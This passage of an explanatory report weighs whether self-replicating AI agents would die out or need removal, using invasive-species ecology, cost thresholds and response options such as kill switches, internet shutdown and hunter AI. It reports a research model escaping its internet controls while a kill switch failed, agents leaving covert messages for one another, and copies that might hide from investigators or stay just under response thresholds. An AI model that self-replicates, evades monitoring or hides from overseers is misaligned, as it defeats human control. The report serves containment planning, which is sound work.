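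Even a complete set of patches would stop only new infections through the patched flaws. Copies already running would remain until someone removed them or the machines failed. If no new copies appeared and 1% of the old ones stopped each day, half would still be running after 69 days. The population would eventually die out, provided every route of infection stayed closed. Patching is a form of control, as are the other ways to stop an adaptive worm from spreading that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists: dividing up networks, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen login details.

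Cloud companies, payment services and AI developers can close accounts that a self-spreading system uses. This is also a form of control, and its effect depends on how much the copies rely on the same services. If every copy calls a model that runs on one company's servers, the company can stop them all by cutting off access. Nolan notes that frontier models may have trillions of parameters and need data centres, which makes it easier for developers to find and stop them.

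Closing accounts does much less against a system that carries its own weights. Guan and colleagues' worm used no commercial AI service, so no provider could have blocked its requests. In the tests by Air and colleagues, some agents downloaded weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine. Taking those weights offline would stop this, but most of the successful copies did not depend on downloading them. Freezing the pooled money in the worked example would be more effective, since no copy could fund a successor until the system found another way to hold its earnings.

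### Malfunctioning copies

Malfunction is the clearest spontaneous cause of decline. A copy might crash, lose its connection, fail to set up the next one or stop pursuing its goal. In the tests by Air and colleagues, models that had accepted the task usually failed at the copying stage because a transfer timed out or they ran out of room for the text they were working with. Refusals could also end a chain of copies, though people can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse by training it further.

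An agent that copies its weights file makes a perfect copy, according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), so the weights do not degrade over generations, and copying alone does not produce Darwinian evolution. A population can still improve. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Bad notes could presumably spread mistakes in the same way.

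Identical weights could make a collapse more sudden. If an input or a software update made the model fail, every copy that received it might fail at once, as disease might spread quickly through closely related ants. But Air and colleagues found that agents set up their copies with different startup scripts and settings. A fault in one setup might therefore leave the others running, and that smaller population could grow again.

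A very small population can also die out by chance. If each copy has a 5% chance a day of producing a successor and a 4% chance of failing, the population grows on average, but the descendants of a single copy still have about an 80% chance of dying out. With ten copies at the start, the chance is about 10%. Many self-spreading systems could therefore disappear soon after release, but, as with introduced species, those failures would be a poor guide to whether an established one would die out.

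Even after every running copy is gone, weights left on an idle disk can start a new population if someone runs them again. Garlic mustard similarly returns from buried seed after every visible plant has gone. If the model is open-weight, many other people may have the same weights for ordinary reasons, and any of their copies could also be used to start a new population.

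## Whether to rely on burnout of AI systems

Relying on burnout means leaving a self-spreading AI system alone because its copies will probably fail or run out of resources. The decision rule for invasive species applies here too, but for AI systems the chance of a decline is the hardest quantity in the rule to estimate.

### The chance of burnout

Managers of an introduced bird can consult surveys of other introduced birds, but no such record exists for self-spreading AI systems. Only many burnouts would provide much reassurance. If the first ten established populations all burned out, the chance of the next one persisting could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). That limit would fall to 5% only after 59 burnouts in a row. Even then, the record would apply only to similar systems, and developers keep releasing more capable models.

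People can also start new populations from the same weights. If they start 20 independent populations, each with a 95% chance of burning out, there is a 64% chance that at least one persists.

Responders who don't know the chance of burnout can still work out how high it would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose copies are running on 20 rented machines. Trying to stop them costs $50,000, including the disruption to other customers, and has an 80% chance of success. If the copies would cause $100 million of damage unless they burned out or were stopped, trying to stop them is worthwhile unless the chance of burnout is above 99.9%.

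But most such populations might be harmless. If only one in 1,000 would cause that damage, the average later loss is $100,000, and waiting is cheaper if the chance of burnout is above about 38%. If stopping the copies cost $1,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold would return to about 99%. Cheap responses therefore make sense even when the danger and the chance of burnout are both very uncertain.

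### From a few machines to many

Removal is most likely to work while all the copies are on a few known machines, especially if one company controls them. If each machine has a 99% chance of a successful clean-up, responders have an 82% chance of clearing 20 machines. With 1,000 machines, the chance of clearing them all at the first attempt is about one in 23,000. A population that doubles every three days would grow from 20 copies to 1,000 in about 17 days.

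Scattered copies also run on machines with many owners, some of whom won't know that their machines are infected or won't answer a warning from abroad. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

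If a developer's private weights have leaked to 20 machines and nowhere else, cleaning those machines ends the problem. With an open-weight model, responders can stop every running copy, but they can't recall the files that other people have downloaded. They then can't eradicate the model, and can realistically only suppress it for as long as new copies appear. Somani and colleagues add that open models are hard to monitor because people can modify them with little oversight.

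Some later losses would be permanent. Stolen medical records that a system has published don't become private again, even if the system burns out the next day. Passwords that one population has passed on to others also don't become secure again when that population dies out.

### Arguments for small populations and for persistence

Populations may be small partly because copies without permission to use computers have to find or steal them. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) points out that a rogue AI "might need to scrounge for resources among disparate devices", while an AI built to hunt it could use whole data centres. Newer commercial models could also take over the paid work that some copies depend on.

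Some security specialists are instead optimistic because they expect control to work. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports experts' view that people can largely control the risks from language models with established security measures and policies. Vermeer's point about scarce computing power similarly concerns whether the rogue AI or its hunters would win. Neither argument is a prediction that the copies would die out if nobody acted.

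People who expect AI systems to persist point to how many machines a system could use and how hard it would be to reach them all. Vermeer starts from a system that has spread around the world, or is likely to, and finds no reliable technical means of removing it. But he assumes a system far more capable than any in the replication tests, one that can survive without people to maintain its equipment. His paper shows how hard a worst case would be to reverse, but it doesn't estimate how likely a weaker system is to persist.

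The two expectations are partly compatible, because a shortage of computing power or money could keep a population small without eliminating it. Even a few hundred copies could do serious harm, since one copy with the right password can empty a database.

### Reversible responses

According to Sims and colleagues' model of invasive species, managers should immediately start measures they can cancel and wait longer before taking irreversible ones, unless the invader spreads very fast. For AI systems, it helps to distinguish between undoing a measure and undoing its consequences.

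| Response | How people reverse it | What they may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a job | Restart it | Working time |
| Suspend an account | Reinstate it | A legitimate customer's lost business |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Services it would have provided |
| Wipe a machine | Restore it from backup | Unsaved data and evidence of the intrusion |
| Shut down much of the internet | Reconnect networks | Lives and income lost in the meantime |
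| Release an AI to attack the copies | Use a kill switch, if it works | Control of the released AI |

OpenAI has built a fast version of the first response. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards from training to release, including a central "Control Room" for research jobs that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that the Control Room acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their programs. For frontier models, output also stops if the Control Room fails.

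On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

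The model did not copy itself, but a different model in Air and colleagues' test spread from one rented machine to three deliberately vulnerable ones in a few hours. If responders wait that long, they may face several machines instead of one.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Most of the work could resume, but TechSpot reports that the company abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. Even a pause that people can end may therefore cause permanent losses.

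A central off switch also works only on machines connected to it. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the developer needs help from cloud companies, payment services or the owners of infected machines to stop it. Isolating an infected machine prevents the copy from spreading over the network, but the copy can keep running and damage whatever is stored there.

### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet. One is to stop the largest networks from announcing the routes by which data can reach them. This could make most of the internet unreachable, but the US government would need to control nearly all of those networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.

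Another plan is to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. This makes the plan more practical than taking over the large networks, but many other computers store copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI system might also avoid lookups by using the numerical addresses directly.

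The third is to disconnect the undersea cables between continents and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000 of these exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Cutting off the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Vermeer concludes that these measures would at best contain the AI system, and people would still have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of industrial equipment. Suppose it cost $20 billion a day, lasted ten days and had a 10% chance of leading to the system's removal. Each success would cost $2 trillion on average, so a shutdown would make sense only to prevent a catastrophe on that scale.

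### Nuclear pulses and hunter AI

Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings could shield many of the computers inside, and the pulses could also destroy equipment that people need to fight the AI system. Other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

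He thinks specialised AI tools are more promising, though highly speculative. A "hunter/killer" AI would spread to infected machines and delete the rogue system. Tools he calls "digital vermin" would instead multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs.

Vermeer compares releasing digital vermin to introducing an invasive pest. They might reduce the rogue system but occupy even more machines than it did, as quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels and increased the total harm. A kill switch could help people remove the vermin afterwards, but Vermeer warns that the rogue system might find and use it. Keeping a hunter under tight human control could also make it less effective against an opponent with no such limits.

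Releasing either kind of tool would be hard to reverse. Sims and colleagues' model assumes that control works. Very fast spread alone doesn't justify a measure that may fail and also create a second self-spreading population. Vermeer concludes, more practically, that governments should prevent such a crisis and agree on coordinated responses in advance. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimism about global measures doesn't apply to a small outbreak.

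### Response plans in 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The three US agencies, which are responsible for technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity, advise organisations to shut down unwanted activity and to check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

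These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. If a criminal released a self-spreading system, its spread on the criminal's orders would not count as a control incident, and the owner of an infected machine would need ordinary cybersecurity advice instead.

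Such advice should still be useful. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a November alert about tools that let attackers use AI agents to break into computers. According to the alert, these tools exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attackers but work faster and on a larger scale. If self-spreading systems do the same, familiar defences will help, provided owners apply them quickly.

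Governments also need to decide when an incident becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this in 2025. The general US scale for cyberattacks, described in Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, has six levels based on expected consequences. Level zero covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, and level five covers imminent threats to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. An early report of a few copies of a self-spreading AI system might therefore rank at the bottom of the scale just when the copies would be easiest to remove. A threshold for such systems should also account for how fast they are multiplying.

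Even identifying the cause may take time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only about a week into the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A real population of agents that doubled every three days would grow fivefold in a week. Participants needed to know who or what was behind the attack to shape an international response, but a company can isolate an infected machine before anyone knows this.

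OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. This could reduce the number of machines open to attack, but it would not by itself give anyone authority to clean machines in another country.

### False alarms

Self-spreading copies may look like ordinary AI agents, so fast responses will sometimes stop legitimate work. Suppose a cloud company runs a million AI jobs a day, ten of which belong to a self-spreading system. Its detector catches nine of the ten but also flags one in 1,000 legitimate jobs. The company gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

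If pausing a job briefly costs $5, responding to every alarm costs about $5,000 a day, or $560 for each real copy stopped. Suspending each flagged customer for a day instead, at $2,000 each, costs about $2 million, or $224,000 per copy. The company would do better to pause every flagged job and suspend an account only after a second check. If that check clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones, about 45% of the remaining alarms will be correct.

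In August 2026, TechSpot reported that OpenAI staff must pause activity if they cannot dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The time limit is meant to prevent investigations from becoming an excuse for delay. It puts the burden of proof on those who want the job to continue, which makes sense when a pause does little harm, but the same rule would be dangerous for a hospital's computer system or a national network.

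Monitoring AI systems without intervening also costs money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned about how much computing power its safeguards would need. Estimates put monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. At that rate, a company that spends $100 million on running models would spend about $20 million more on monitoring them.

### Differences from living invaders

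An AI system may be able to hide on purpose. If its copies stop communicating when investigators start looking, the investigators could mistake the fall in activity for burnout. A system that learned that officials would act at 1,000 infected machines could try to stay at 900. Invasive animals can be hard to find, but they can't learn what officials plan to do and adjust to it.

Copies might also coordinate in ways their operators did not expect. During OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be separate used an internal software library to leave messages for one another, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident only the day after the library became unstable and stopped working.

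However, copies that hide by lying dormant are still lost when owners replace the infected machines. If owners replace 2% of those machines each day, half the copies will be gone in about 34 days. The population has to become active again to replace them, unless someone keeps the weights elsewhere. Investigators should therefore keep looking for both active copies and stored files after an apparent burnout.

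Self-spreading AI systems also depend on electricity, networks and computer chips that people supply. This makes them easier to control than most invaders, because wildlife managers can't cut off an animal's food supply in 35 seconds. This dependence is weaker evidence for burnout, because people will keep the electricity and networks running for their own purposes, and copies can keep using them until someone intervenes.

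Rapid obsolescence could make AI populations shorter-lived than plant or animal populations. But they may also multiply much faster. If a model became obsolete after a year, a population that doubled every three days could double about 120 times before then, producing far more copies than the world's computers could hold. Obsolescence would therefore come too late to prevent most of the spread unless something else had already stopped the growth.

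Two other differences make AI systems harder to contain. A single copy can start a population without a mate, and it can send its weights to another continent in hours or less. Managers can often concentrate on the edge of an invaded area, but a digital population has no edge. Responders would have to watch the services and kinds of machines that the copies use, wherever they are.

### When monitored waiting could be justified

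Before choosing to wait, responders would need a reliable estimate of how many copies exist, which two independent searches can help provide. If cloud companies find 80 copies, network specialists find 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. If only 12 appear on both, the estimate rises to 400. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. The method underestimates the total if some copies can hide from both searches, so a large overlap between the lists suggests that few copies were missed but doesn't prove it.

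Responders would also need evidence that the copies were failing to replace themselves even without human intervention. They could run the system in a sealed network with similar machines and security flaws, and count the successors each copy produced. Outside the laboratory, they would have to record every copy that people removed, so as not to mistake the effects of human control for burnout.

The best evidence for burnout would be a known cause that affects every copy, like the parasite that kills tawny crazy ant populations. For example, all the copies might depend on a hosted model that its provider has scheduled to retire on Friday. Investigators would still have to check that the copies couldn't switch to another model. A general belief that AI systems soon become obsolete would not be enough.

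Waiting also requires a reason not to remove the copies now. If removing them from a factory's control computer would stop dangerous machinery, engineers might isolate the computer and clean it when it is safe to do so. The owner of an infected laptop that controls no such machinery gains little by waiting to see whether the copy dies out.

Even without burnout, a short wait can sometimes make removal more effective. Suppose investigators have found ten of 30 copies of an AI system, and the population doubles every three days. Removing those ten immediately leaves 20, which grow to about 32 in two days. If investigators spend those two days tracing the other copies, the population grows to about 48, but removing 90% of them simultaneously leaves about five. Waiting is worthwhile only if the damage in those two days is tolerable and the search is likely to succeed.

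Any plan to wait needs to set the number of copies at which responders will act, based on how many they can handle. Suppose they can remove up to 1,000, count once a week and need three days to organise a response. If the population doubles every three days, it can grow tenfold in the ten days between one count and the response to the next, so they should act at about 100 copies. If their searches find only half the copies, they should act when they count 50.

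Responders should also act below that number if a copy reaches a sensitive system, gets access to more money or finds a new way to spread. They should set the deadline for the forecast burnout days or weeks away, and already have the money and legal authority for removal. If copies are still running when the deadline passes, responders should remove them rather than extend the wait.
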